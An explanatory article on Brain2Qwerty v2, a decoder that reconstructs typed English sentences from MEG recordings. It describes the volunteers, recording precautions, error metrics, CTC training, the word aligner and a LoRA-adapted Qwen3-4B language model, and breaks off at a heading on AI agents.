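# Brain2Qwerty v2: how nine volunteers were recorded while typing, and how the decoder was trained and tested

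## What the study set out to do

Brain2Qwerty v2 is a computer system that uses the magnetic fields around a person's head to reconstruct the sentence they are typing. FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, built it with the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language (BCBL), a research institute in San Sebastián, and several French institutions. Zhang, Levy and colleagues presented the system on 29 June 2026 in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. Meta announced it the same day in *From Brain Waves to Words*.

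The paper has twelve authors. Mingfang (Lucy) Zhang and Jarod Lévy are listed first, and the neuroscientist Jean-Rémi King, who leads this line of work at FAIR, is listed last. Svetlana Pinet, who studies language production at BCBL, is also a co-author. Road to VR's *Meta’s Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy* lists the French institutions involved: the research bodies CNRS, Inria and CEA (through its NeuroSpin centre), the universities PSL, Paris Cité, Paris-Saclay and Lille, and the Adolphe de Rothschild hospital foundation.

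### The problem

A stroke, an injury or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis can take away a person's ability to speak or type. A brain-computer interface offers a way around the damage by recording brain activity and turning it into text or commands. The most accurate interfaces use electrodes that surgeons place on or in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, for instance, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave people with paralysis a keyboard that responds to attempted finger movements.

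Such devices require brain surgery, which carries risks of haemorrhage and infection. Implants are also hard to keep working for more than several months, according to *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, the preprint on the first Brain2Qwerty, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded that current implants do not scale easily to the large number of patients who cannot communicate.

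Interfaces that need no surgery have so far been slow and tiring. Many ask the user to stare at flickering letters, or to imagine moving a hand or foot for a long time, because those tasks produce brain patterns that a simple program can pick out. Even then, accuracy is modest. Lévy and colleagues cite a public benchmark on which software correctly identified which of four movements a person was imagining 43.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

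Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how well whole, natural sentences could be decoded from brain activity recorded outside the skull during typing, a task people already do quickly. The nine volunteers were healthy and physically pressed the keys. The study therefore measures how well a decoder can read typing from the brain, but does not test whether a paralysed person could communicate this way.

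### Recording the brain from outside

Neurons communicate through small electric currents, which produce magnetic fields. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records those fields from outside the head, many times a second. BCBL's *MEG* (2019) describes the centre's scanner, a Megin Triux Neo with 306 sensors in a rigid helmet. Its 102 magnetometers measure the strength of the field, and its 204 planar gradiometers measure how the field changes over a short distance.

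The magnetic fields of the Earth, phones and power lines are millions of times stronger than the brain's, according to Road to VR, so the scanner stands in a magnetically shielded room, and BCBL adds active noise cancelling and filtering software. The scanner is bulky because its superconducting sensors must be kept very cold with liquid helium. Volunteers must also keep their heads still. Nobody can wear such a device at home, and BCBL's listed price is 500 euros an hour for outside non-profit groups and 1,000 euros for companies. At the lower rate, the 90 hours of recording behind Brain2Qwerty v2 would cost 45,000 euros.

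Electroencephalography (EEG) is the older and more portable technique. It uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the voltages that the same neurons produce. Both methods follow brain activity at the scale of milliseconds. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, explains that the skull dampens and blurs the electrical signal, while magnetic fields pass through bone and tissue almost undistorted.

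Lévy and colleagues measured the difference by having people do the same typing task with each device. They first trained a simple linear classifier to tell which hand had pressed a key. It was right up to 74% of the time with MEG and 64% with EEG. When the classifier had to identify the key itself, accuracy fell to 22% with MEG and 16% with EEG, while always guessing the most common character would have scored 14%. This simple classifier could therefore extract almost no information about the specific key from EEG, and only a little more from MEG.

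### Why typing

A decoder learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. Typing supplies these labels because the computer logs which key was pressed and when, so researchers can match each character to the brain signal around that keystroke. A sentence of 30 characters yields 30 labelled examples. Silent thought can't be labelled this way because there is no outside record of which word a person was thinking at a given moment.

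Speech would also leave a record, as sound, but Pinet says in Parke's *Meta and BCBL collaborate to boost AI in neuroscience* that moving the mouth and tongue badly corrupts the brain recording. Fingers move well away from the helmet. In the first Brain2Qwerty study, the keyboard was 70 centimetres from the sensors.

Listening avoids the movement problem, but so far it has been harder to decode. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) cites an attempt to reconstruct heard sentences from ten hours of MEG per person, in which about 66% of characters were wrong. The first Brain2Qwerty had less than half that error rate with about one hour per person. The two projects differed in many ways besides the task, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of how much typing helps.

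Typing helps the decoder partly because it involves finger movements, which also limits what the results mean. Lévy and colleagues found that when their decoder got a letter wrong, its answer tended to be close to the right key on the keyboard. The distance between two keys correlated strongly with how often the decoder confused them (0.73 in magnitude). They concluded that the decoder relies mainly on the brain's control of the fingers. The decoder also did worse on characters that the volunteer had mistyped, which supports this conclusion.

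### How to score a decoded sentence

The character error rate (CER) compares the decoded text with the true sentence. It counts the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the true sentence:

CER = (substitutions + deletions + additions) ÷ characters in the true sentence

The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with words in place of characters. Word accuracy is one minus the WER.

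Suppose the true sentence is "the baker sold warm bread", which has 5 words and 25 characters, including spaces. A decoder produces "the baker told warm bead". Replacing the "s" with a "t" and dropping the "r" are two character errors out of 25, a CER of 8%. The errors are in different words, so the WER is two out of five, or 40%, and word accuracy is 60%. If the decoder had also inserted the word "very" before "warm", the WER would be three out of five, or 60%. Because insertions count as errors, a WER can exceed 100%.

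Neither measure accounts for meaning. Decoding "sold" as "told" counts the same as a wrong word that makes the sentence unintelligible. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, because a decoder that always outputs real words may replace a nearly correct string of letters with a completely different word.

### The first version

Brain2Qwerty v1 appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026, the same month its successor appeared. The team recruited 35 healthy volunteers at BCBL, all right-handed native Spanish speakers and skilled typists. They recorded 20 with EEG and 20 with MEG, including five with both. Metal made one MEG recording unusable, which left 19 people in that group. Each volunteer spent about an hour typing short Spanish sentences from memory just after reading them.

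The decoder had three stages:

- A convolutional network, a kind of neural network that looks for local patterns, took in half a second of signal around each keystroke, from 200 milliseconds before the key press to 300 milliseconds after it. One layer of this network adapted to the individual volunteer.
- A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then looked at all the keystrokes of a sentence together and revised each guess in the light of the others.
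- Finally, an n-gram model, which knows how often short sequences of letters occur, corrected the result. The team had trained it on Spanish Wikipedia, using sequences of nine characters. At each position the system added the transformer's score for a letter to five times the n-gram model's score, and it kept the 30 most promising strings as it went along.

One sentence from the preprint shows what each stage contributed. A volunteer typed "LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS" ("the theories reduce the numbers"). The convolutional network alone produced "LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS". Adding the transformer changed this to "LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS", and the n-gram model corrected the remaining errors. It could even correct the volunteers' typing errors, because the team had trained and scored the system against the key a person should have pressed.

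In the v1 preprint, the average character error rate (CER) was 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. The published version has slightly lower figures, 29% and 65%, which The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* also reports. Individual CERs in the preprint ranged from 19% to 45% with MEG, while the best EEG volunteer had a CER of 61%. InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) prints the 29% and 65% next to the v2 results, but they belong to v1. The second version did not use EEG.

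To keep v1 from scoring well by memorizing sentences, the team set aside a tenth of the sentences for testing and kept similar sentences on the same side of the split. The material was still narrow, with only 128 different sentences in a session. The character error rate of the first two stages rose to 68% on words that had not appeared in training.

A more basic weakness was that the system needed the exact time of each keystroke to cut the half-second windows, which also gave it the number of characters in the sentence. A person who cannot press keys cannot provide those times. Lévy and colleagues acknowledged this and added that v1 could not run in real time, because the transformer could not produce any output until the sentence ended.

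### What the second version changed

Version 2 differs from v1 in three main ways. First, it uses ten hours of data from each person instead of one. Second, the decoder receives a continuous recording and locates the characters without any keystroke times, an approach researchers call asynchronous decoding. According to The Decoder, the team credits the larger and more varied dataset with making this harder task feasible. Third, it uses a large language model, Alibaba's Qwen3, which the team adjusted to turn noisy character guesses into coherent sentences. Unlike an n-gram model, which uses only a few letters at a time, a large language model can use the meaning of the whole sentence.

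The language changed too. *Text Without Typing* reports that the nine volunteers typed in English.

| | Brain2Qwerty v1 (MEG part) | Brain2Qwerty v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 19 | 9 |
| Recording per person | about 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Sentences typed | about 5,100 | about 22,000 |
| Language | Spanish | English |
| Keystroke times | required | not required |
| Language model | n-gram model, nine characters | Qwen3, a large language model |

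The two versions differ so much that their published scores are not directly comparable. The best-known v1 score is based on characters in Spanish, while the v2 score is based on words in English. These measures can differ widely for the same sentence, as in the invented example above, where the CER was 8% and the WER was 40%. Across its nine volunteers, Brain2Qwerty v2 had an average WER of 39%, which Meta announced as a word accuracy of 61%.

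## Recording nine volunteers as they typed

The nine volunteers for Brain2Qwerty v2 each spent ten hours in an MEG scanner, typing sentences. Because a decoder can use any signal that accompanies the typing, much of the recording procedure serves to keep out signals from the keyboard, the eyes and the sound of the sentence.

### Who the volunteers were

Meta's announcement does not give the volunteers' ages, sex, handedness or first language. Neither does the report by The Decoder or the abstract by Zhang and colleagues.

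A recruitment notice probably fills some of these gaps. In the undated *How does the brain process language during writing?* on parke.eus, BCBL asked for native English speakers with good typing skills to join a paid study. Participants would listen to sentences and type them in an MEG scanner over ten sessions. The language, task and amount of recording all fit v2. BCBL also mentions its collaboration with Meta, and the contact address matches the name of Daniel Nieto, a co-author of the v2 paper. However, BCBL does not name Brain2Qwerty and may have written the notice for a follow-up study with the same design.

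Applicants first took a typing test of 10 to 15 minutes, for which BCBL paid them 6 euros. Those who were fast and accurate enough could go on to the ten sessions, which were spread over several weeks to suit them and paid 12 euros an hour. BCBL did not publish the pass mark for the test. Participants also had a short magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, which shows the anatomy of the brain, and received a further 200 euros for completing the study. BCBL excluded people with metal implants, as MEG and MRI studies normally do.

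A volunteer paid for ten hours would have earned 326 euros, and all nine together about 2,900 euros. Paid preparation time would raise that somewhat, but the payments would still be small compared with the cost of the scanner time.

The volunteers for v1 are better documented. *DECOMEG*, the description that accompanies the v1 recordings, gives an average age of 31.6 years (standard deviation 5.2) for the 35 participants, 77% of whom were women. BCBL accepted only people who typed with at least 80% accuracy.

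Both studies had good reasons to look for skilled typists. The researchers label the brain signals with text, and every typing error makes a label less reliable. If a volunteer means to type "road" but hits "t" first, the finger movement is for "t" even though the intended letter is "r". Good typists also tend to press a given key with the same finger each time, so their movements for each letter vary less. They have less need to look down at the keyboard, which would shift the head inside the helmet. However, the published accuracy applies to people who type well, and slower or less consistent typists might be harder to decode.

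Researchers often recruit only right-handers, as the v1 study did, because the brain areas for language and hand control vary less among them than in a mixed group. The BCBL notice does not mention handedness.

The v1 volunteers gave their consent, and BCBL ran the recordings under an approved ethics protocol. Meta's announcement of v2 does not name a protocol, but BCBL would ordinarily need approval for such a study, particularly one that includes MRI scans.

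### The scanner and the keyboard

The v2 recordings very probably took place at BCBL in San Sebastián. BCBL is Meta's named partner, its recruitment notice describes the same task, and it recorded the v1 volunteers in its own laboratories, according to Parke. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026), citing Gizmodo, also places the v2 recordings at a research centre in San Sebastián. The article is not fully reliable on v2, since it also states that the system needs to know exactly when the user presses each key, which was true only of v1.

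The v1 team used a 306-channel Megin scanner. BCBL's description of its MEG facility lists only one scanner, which matches v1's, so v2 probably used it too. The facility can present both sounds and images during a recording, as v2 required. A person can sit or lie down in the scanner.

In v1, each of the scanner's 306 channels produced 1,000 readings a second, so the half-second of signal that the decoder used for each keystroke began as 153,000 numbers. Filters removed changes slower than 0.1 cycles per second, including gradual drift in the equipment, and changes faster than 330 cycles per second.

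An ordinary keyboard would spoil such a recording. Many keyboards contain steel parts, which disturb the surrounding magnetic field when they move. A scanner sensitive enough to measure the brain's weak field could pick up even a small disturbance. The disturbance would coincide with the keystroke and might differ from key to key. A decoder could then score well by detecting the keyboard instead of brain activity, and its accuracy alone would not reveal the mistake.

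To prevent this, the v1 team used a custom MRI-safe QWERTY keyboard from HybridMojo. Its keys had silver springs, which are not magnetic in the way steel is. The 70 centimetres between the keyboard and the sensors gave further protection.

The risk is greater for v2 because its decoder has to find the keystrokes in a continuous recording, and a magnetic keyboard would mark the time of each one. Meta's announcement does not describe the v2 keyboard, but the team would have needed one without magnetic parts, and the v1 keyboard was an obvious choice.

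Each session included a short finger-tapping task, which helps researchers find the sensors that respond most to a person's finger movements. Alongside the MEG signal, the v1 team also tracked the volunteers' eyes and filmed their head position. BCBL left the videos, the eye tracking and the MRI scans out of the public dataset because they could be used to identify people.

### What happened in one trial

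In v1, the volunteer began each trial by reading a Spanish statement of five to eight words on a screen, one word at a time. After the last word, a small cross appeared for 1.5 seconds. When it disappeared, the volunteer typed the sentence from memory, and the screen did not show the typed letters.

In v2, the volunteer heard the sentence instead of reading it. The Decoder reports that after a brief pause, the volunteer typed the sentence without seeing the text. The model received only the signals from the typing phase. One of the English sentences was "cars are not allowed on this road".

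| | Brain2Qwerty v1 (MEG part) | Brain2Qwerty v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | on a screen, one word at a time | by sound |
| Pause before typing | 1.5 seconds | brief, exact length not stated |
| Typed text visible | no | no |
| Sentences | 128 different Spanish statements per session, 5 to 8 words each | English, more varied, origin and length not stated |
| Sessions per person | one for most volunteers | ten, if BCBL's notice belongs to this study |
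| Breaks | typing divided into two blocks | not stated |
| Scanner | Megin, 306 channels | probably the same |
| Keyboard | custom, with silver springs | not stated |

#### Listening instead of reading

Meta's announcement does not explain the change from reading to listening, but the change means that volunteers have to work out spellings they would have just seen if they had read the sentence. In the sentence about cars, "allowed" sounds the same as "aloud" and "road" the same as "rode", so the typist has to understand the sentence to choose the right letters.

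This brings v2 slightly closer to ordinary writing, in which people also start from words and meanings and produce the letters themselves. But the volunteers were still typing dictated sentences rather than composing their own. The word "natural" in the paper's title refers to the kind of sentence they typed.

Listening also avoids the eye movements of reading, which create electric and magnetic signals that MEG sensors pick up. People move their eyes constantly when they read a line of text. The v1 team reduced the need for such movements by showing one word at a time, and in v2 the volunteers had nothing to read.

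#### The pause

The brain's response to a word continues after the word has ended. If volunteers started typing immediately, their response to the end of the sentence would overlap with the first keystrokes. The decoder could then pick up traces of a word the person had just heard or read. That would raise its score in the experiment but wouldn't help in practice, because people who want to say something of their own don't hear or read the sentence first.

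The pause lets most of this response fade. Leaving the listening phase out of the decoder's input gives more protection, because the decoder never receives the brain's direct response to hearing the sentence.

Even with both measures, volunteers have to remember the sentence until they finish typing it, and they may repeat it silently. Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) used the v1 recordings in *From Thought to Action* to study how the brain turns a sentence into individual keystrokes. Pinet, a co-author, explained in Parke that the brain begins with abstract representations and gradually converts them into actions. It also represents successive words and actions at the same time. The signal around one keystroke may therefore contain information about the letters and words on either side of it.

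BCBL's recruitment notice was also about this overlap. The researchers wanted to find out how the brain selects each word in the right order when several words of the sentence are active at once. If the notice was for the v2 study, the ten sessions served basic research on language as well as the training of a decoder.

#### Typing without seeing the text

If letters appeared on the screen as the volunteer typed, each keystroke would trigger a visual response within a fraction of a second, while the brain was still controlling that keystroke or the next. The decoder might then learn to recognise letters that the volunteer was reading. The volunteer's eyes would also follow the growing line of text, adding signals to the recording.

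The brain can detect typing errors, sometimes unconsciously, even when people cannot see what they have typed. Researchers found this in an experiment, described by Carnegie Mellon University, in which 17 right-handed people typed to dictation, the same basic task as in v2. The v2 recordings therefore probably contain some brain activity related to errors. This activity would come from the brain, so it is less of a problem than interference from a keyboard or screen, but it could make mistyped letters harder to decode.

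### How much the volunteers typed

The nine volunteers typed the 22,000 sentences over 90 hours of recording, an average of about 2,440 sentences per person and one sentence roughly every 15 seconds.

The nine volunteers typed 22,000 sentences in total. Some reports give this as the number per participant, but each volunteer would then have had to hear, remember and type a new sentence every 1.6 seconds for ten hours, which is impossible.

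The v1 volunteers worked at almost the same pace. They typed about 5,100 sentences in 21.5 hours of MEG recording, or 237 an hour. The sentences totaled 193,000 characters, an average of about 38 each.

Meta describes the ten hours per person as time spent "actively typing", but the pace suggests that the total includes the listening and the pauses. The sentence about cars has 33 characters, counting spaces. Taking the full 15 seconds to type it would mean a speed of about 26 words a minute, which is slow for people whom BCBL may have selected partly for speed. At 50 words a minute, the sentence would take about 8 seconds, and each volunteer would have spent between five and six of the ten hours pressing keys.

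#### More hours from fewer people

A v1 session lasted 0.93 hours on average. Sixteen of the 19 MEG volunteers did one session, two did two, and one did three. These 23 sessions account for the 21.5 hours.

The v2 team therefore collected about four times as much data in total, from fewer than half as many people. A v2 volunteer typed about 2,440 sentences, compared with an average of 268 for a v1 volunteer.

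These numbers matter most for rare letters. The average v1 volunteer typed about 10,000 characters. If the English sentences were about as long as the Spanish ones, a v2 volunteer typed more than 90,000. A letter that makes up one character in a thousand would then occur more than 90 times in a v2 volunteer's data but only about 10 times in a v1 volunteer's, which is very few examples for learning a pattern in a noisy signal.

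Volunteers in v1 must also have typed many sentences more than once, because the 5,100 sentences over 23 sessions average about 222 per session, and each session used only 128 different ones. Repetition helps researchers average out noise, but it gives a decoder fewer new words and letter combinations to learn from.

The Decoder reports that the v2 sentences were far more varied than those in v1, but it does not say how many different sentences there were or whether all nine volunteers typed the same ones. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much of v2's advantage over v1 comes from the variety and how much from the additional hours.

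Recording one person many times also adds a difficulty that didn't arise with most v1 volunteers. The helmet is rigid, and a person's head sits in it slightly differently at each visit, so the same brain activity reaches the sensors in a slightly different pattern. If each v2 volunteer came for ten sessions over several weeks, the recordings include this variation, and the decoder had to learn to handle it. The same problem would occur every time someone put on a practical device.

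#### Compared with other MEG datasets

Ten hours per person is a lot for MEG. In *LibriBrain*, Özdogan, Landau and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 50 hours from one person who listened to nearly all the Sherlock Holmes stories. They described it as five times larger than the next comparable dataset and 50 times larger than most. Those ratios imply that a typical dataset contains about one hour per person, as v1 did, and that v2's ten hours are close to the previous maximum.

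The two projects used expensive scanner time differently. With 50 hours from one listener, researchers can study a single brain in great detail, but they cannot tell whether another person would give similar results. Nine volunteers allow some comparison between people but are too few to show how accuracy varies across the population, especially if BCBL chose all nine for their typing.

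## Training the decoder on the recordings

Each sentence the volunteers typed became one training example, pairing a stretch of MEG signal with the corresponding text. The decoder has three stages, and *Text Without Typing* describes a separate training goal for each.

| Stage | Input | Output | Training goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | MEG signal | characters, and a vector for each | make the true string of characters more probable |
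| Aligner | character vectors | one vector per word | bring each vector close to the language model's own vector for the true word |
| Language model (Qwen3-4B) | characters and word vectors | the sentence | make the true sentence more probable |

A vector, also called an embedding, is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent something, such as a letter or a word. Networks tend to give similar vectors to things that play similar roles.

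### The signal that goes in

Typing "cars are not allowed on this road" takes about eight seconds. At v1's rate of 1,000 readings a second from each of 306 channels, a recording of that length contains about 2.4 million numbers. The v2 decoder has to find the sentence's 33 characters in them without being given any keystroke times.

Zhang and colleagues used deep learning to find and identify the characters together, which they list as one of three main ways AI made v2's accuracy possible. An alternative is to detect key presses first and then classify the signal around each one, but the second step cannot recover a keystroke that the first step missed.

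Meta describes the result as decoding "directly from raw brain signals". Researchers usually still filter an MEG recording and reduce the number of readings per second before training a network on it. For example, another team's MEG decoder for speech, described in *MEGConformer* (2025), used 250 readings a second. Meta's announcement does not give v2's filters or sampling rate, but "raw" probably means only that no hand-built detector came first.

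The decoder also still depends on the experiment in one respect: the researchers cut the recording into sentences before decoding it.

### The encoder

The encoder begins with a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer slides a small set of weights along the recording and computes the same weighted sum at every position. If one set of weights detects the magnetic pattern that accompanies a press of the left index finger, it detects that pattern wherever the press occurs in the sentence.

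A conformer then processes the output. Gulati, Qin and colleagues at Google designed this type of network for speech recognition (*Conformer*, 2020), which is a similar problem because it also turns a long signal into a short text, with no marks to show where each letter belongs. A conformer combines convolution, which is good at local patterns, with attention. For each moment in the sequence, attention calculates how relevant every other moment is and mixes in information from the relevant ones.

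A conformer consists of a stack of identical blocks. Each block takes a sequence x and computes:

x₁ = x + ½ FeedForward(x)

x₂ = x₁ + Attention(x₁)

x₃ = x₂ + Convolution(x₂)

output = Normalise(x₃ + ½ FeedForward(x₃))

The feed-forward layers transform each moment separately, and the last step keeps the numbers in a stable range. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so information from the signal can pass through many blocks without getting lost.

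Gulati and colleagues tested how much the design mattered by turning a conformer back into an ordinary transformer one feature at a time, keeping the number of weights the same. On the harder of two sets of speech recordings, the word error rate rose from 4.3% to 5.6%. They found the convolution was the most important difference.

Those results come from speech, but the combination should suit typing too. The movement for one key lasts a fraction of a second, and convolution captures such local patterns. Brain activity for neighbouring letters and words overlaps, so signal from elsewhere in the sentence can help identify a letter.

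Some evidence also comes from *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026), which decoded speech from the electrical activity of one person's facial muscles. Replacing an older encoder with a conformer reduced the word error rate from 40.6% to 26.1%. Some of the gain may come from additional context, because the conformer used the whole sentence while the older encoder used only the signal up to each moment. A decoder that uses later signal has to wait for it, which matters for real-time use.

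Attention takes a lot of computation on long recordings because it compares every moment with every other. Eight seconds at 1,000 readings a second would require 64 million comparisons in each attention step. In Gulati and colleagues' design, a convolutional layer first shortens the sequence. A tenfold reduction in length would cut the comparisons a hundredfold, to 640,000.

### Training without keystroke times

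For each short time step, the encoder gives a probability to every possible character. The training data doesn't show which character is correct at each step, so in v2 the encoder has to learn from the sentence as a whole. Madishetty, who discusses v2 as related work, reports that the team used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a standard method in speech and handwriting recognition.

Hannun (2017) explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* that CTC adds a "blank" to the list of characters. The encoder can choose the blank when there is no new letter to output. A sequence with one symbol per time step is called an alignment. To turn an alignment into text, the program first merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks.

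Suppose the word is "cat" and the recording has six time steps. With a hyphen for the blank, some possible alignments are:

| Alignment | After merging repeats | After deleting blanks |
|---|---|---|
| c c - a t t | c - a t | cat |
| - c a a - t | - c a - t | cat |
| c a t - - - | c a t - | cat |
| c c a - a t | c a - a t | caat |

The first three alignments differ only in when each letter occurs and how long it lasts, so all of them count as correct. The fourth is incorrect because the blank between the two a's keeps them from merging. The same rule makes double letters possible: to produce "allowed", the encoder has to output a blank between the two l's, or they would merge into one.

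CTC adds up the probabilities of all the alignments that produce the true text. If X is the recording, Y is the true text, T is the number of time steps, and A is an alignment made up of the symbols a₁ to a_T, then

p(Y | X) = Σ ∏ pₜ(aₜ | X)

The product ∏ over time steps 1 to T gives the probability of one alignment. The sum Σ adds these probabilities for every alignment that collapses to Y. Training minimises the negative logarithm of p(Y | X), which makes the true text more probable.

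A shorter word makes the sum easier to follow. Suppose the word is "at", there are three time steps, and the encoder gives these probabilities:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five alignments collapse to "at". Their probabilities are 0.126 for "a a t", 0.126 for "a t t", 0.168 for "a - t", 0.063 for "- a t" and 0.036 for "a t -". These add up to 0.519, so the encoder gives the word a probability of about 52%, even though no single alignment has more than 17%.

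Training adjusts the encoder more toward the more probable alignments, so the encoder gradually settles on a timing for each letter. It could settle on the wrong timing for one sentence. But a common letter occurs thousands of times in the recordings, at many positions, and the encoder can make all those sentences probable only by outputting the letter when the matching brain signal occurs.

There are 84 alignments for "cat" in six steps and about 10⁴⁰ for a text of 50 characters in 100 steps, which is too many to add up their probabilities one at a time. In the standard shortcut, which Hannun describes, the program merges two alignments when they have produced the same part of the text by the same step, and continues with their combined probability.

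CTC assumes that the letters come in the same order as their signals, which is reasonable for typing. It also treats the symbol at each time step as independent of the others given the recording, which is a more serious limitation. Choosing a "q" does not make a "u" more likely at the next step, even though "u" almost always follows "q" in English. Hannun notes that CTC systems are therefore weak at learning a language's patterns, and that adding a separate language model usually helps a lot.

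The method of reading text from the probabilities also affects accuracy. The simplest method takes the most probable symbol at each step, but it can miss a text whose probability is spread over many alignments. Blanks can also replace letters in the output, and Madishetty found that they dominated the output of the older facial-muscle encoder. Lowering the blanks' score, without retraining the network, cut the word error rate on 200 sentences from 77.6% to 60.6%.

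### From characters to words

The encoder's text contains many errors and does not show the probability the encoder assigned to each letter. If "road" comes out as "rosd", the text does not show that "a" was nearly as probable as "s". The vectors inside the encoder can preserve some of this information, and the aligner is meant to pass it on in a form that the language model can use.

First, a simple neural network transforms the vector for each character. The aligner then uses the spaces in the encoder's text to group the characters into words, and averages the vectors in each group:

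w = (1/n) × (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the transformed vectors for the n characters of a word, and w is the vector for the whole word. A simple average does not depend on the order of the letters, but "tea" and "eat" could still have different averages because the conformer has already mixed information about position and neighbouring letters into each character's vector.

This step depends heavily on the encoder detecting spaces correctly. If it misses the space in "on this", the aligner averages six letters from two words into a single vector, and if it adds a false space, one word is split into two.

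The aligner learns by comparison. According to *Text Without Typing*, training makes each word vector more similar to Qwen3's vector for the true word and less similar to its vectors for other words. The standard loss for this purpose, which researchers call a contrastive loss, is:

loss = −log [ exp(s(w, e)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(s(w, eₖ)/τ) ]

In this formula, e is the language model's vector for the true word. The sum runs over the vectors eₖ of the true word and all the comparison words. The function s measures how similar two vectors are, and the temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The team may have used a variant of this formula, but any version would pull w towards the true word's vector and push it away from the others.

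Suppose the true word is "road", and w has a similarity of 0.6 to "road", 0.5 to "rode" and 0.1 to "this". With a temperature of 0.1, the fraction in brackets is 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. With a temperature of 1, the fraction would be only 0.40. A low temperature therefore magnifies small differences in similarity and concentrates the training on the wrong words most similar to w, such as "rode".

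The team seems to have used a word as a positive example only if the encoder had spelled it correctly. After a missed space, the fourth word in the encoder's text may be the fifth word of the true sentence, and this rule keeps the aligner from learning from the wrong pair. But it also gives the aligner less training on misspelled words, which are the ones the language model most needs help with.

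King's group had used contrastive training before. In *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings* (2022), Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues trained a network to match brain recordings with the speech a person was hearing. From three seconds of MEG, it picked the right segment out of 1,594 possibilities up to 44% of the time. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) describes two groups that had already decoded sentences people were listening to by matching brain activity to a language model's representations.

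In v2, however, the aligner starts from vectors that the encoder learned in order to identify letters. These word vectors may mostly contain information about spelling, which the aligner translates into the language model's terms. *The Decoder* reports that the measurable activity comes mainly from the motor cortex, which supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues say the language-model stage extracts "semantic representations", which could suggest that the system reads a word's meaning from the brain, but the spelling explanation is simpler.

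The word vectors appear to be important. Madishetty reports that giving the language model only the encoder's characters lowered the word error rate by about six percentage points compared with the encoder alone, while the complete system lowered it by 16. The other ten points or so therefore depend on information from the recording that the characters do not contain.

### The language model

The third stage uses Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller Qwen3 models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists it as a dense model with 4 billion parameters, or weights. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every piece of text. The report groups Qwen3-4B with the models intended for "edge-side" use, which means running on local devices instead of in large data centres.

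A language model first turns each piece of its input text into a vector. The aligner has learned to produce vectors of the same kind, so the model can process them alongside the text. Qwen3-4B then generates the sentence one piece at a time, basing each piece on the encoder's characters, the word vectors and the pieces generated so far.

The n-gram model in v1 selected from letters that the earlier stages had proposed, so its corrections stayed close to the signal. Qwen3-4B generates a new sentence instead. This lets it repair a badly garbled word using the meaning of the rest of the sentence, but it can also produce a fluent sentence that has little to do with what the volunteer typed.

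#### Adapting the model to each volunteer

An ordinary language model has not been trained to turn noisy letters and brain-derived vectors into sentences. The team could have retrained all 4 billion of its weights, but each volunteer had typed only about 2,440 sentences, and a model with that many weights can easily memorise so few examples.

The team instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. The method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices (a table of weights), the adapted matrix is

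W = W₀ + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so together they contain 16,000 weights, 1.6% as many as W₀. B starts filled with zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.

Hu and colleagues based LoRA on the idea that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple change to its weights. On several language tests, LoRA matched or outperformed full retraining. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adapter took up 35 megabytes, while the full model took up 350 gigabytes.

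The v2 team trained a separate adapter for each volunteer, using the true sentence as the target. The encoder probably makes somewhat different mistakes for different people, and a personal adapter can learn to correct that person's typical mistakes.

#### Averaging the adapters

The team then averaged the adapters over all nine volunteers. If each person counts equally, the shared correction to a weight matrix is

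ΔW = (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B₉A₉) ÷ 9

Averaging preserves changes that help with everyone's recordings and shrinks changes that suit only one person to a ninth of their size. The shared adapter should therefore contain mostly general skills, such as how to use the word vectors and how to correct common letter errors, but it loses some of the fit to each individual. *Text Without Typing* reports that the team's combined method was clearly more accurate than training on one person alone, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

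Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiplying the averages, gives a different result from averaging the products. Suppose B and A are single numbers, both 1 for one volunteer and both −1 for another. Each product is 1, so the average correction is 1. Averaging first gives 0 for both B and A, so the correction is 0. *Text Without Typing* does not specify which order the team used.

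*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) covers methods that mix several adapters so that a model can generalise across tasks. Brain2Qwerty v2 combines adapters for a similar reason, with volunteers in place of tasks.

### Using AI agents to improve the decoder

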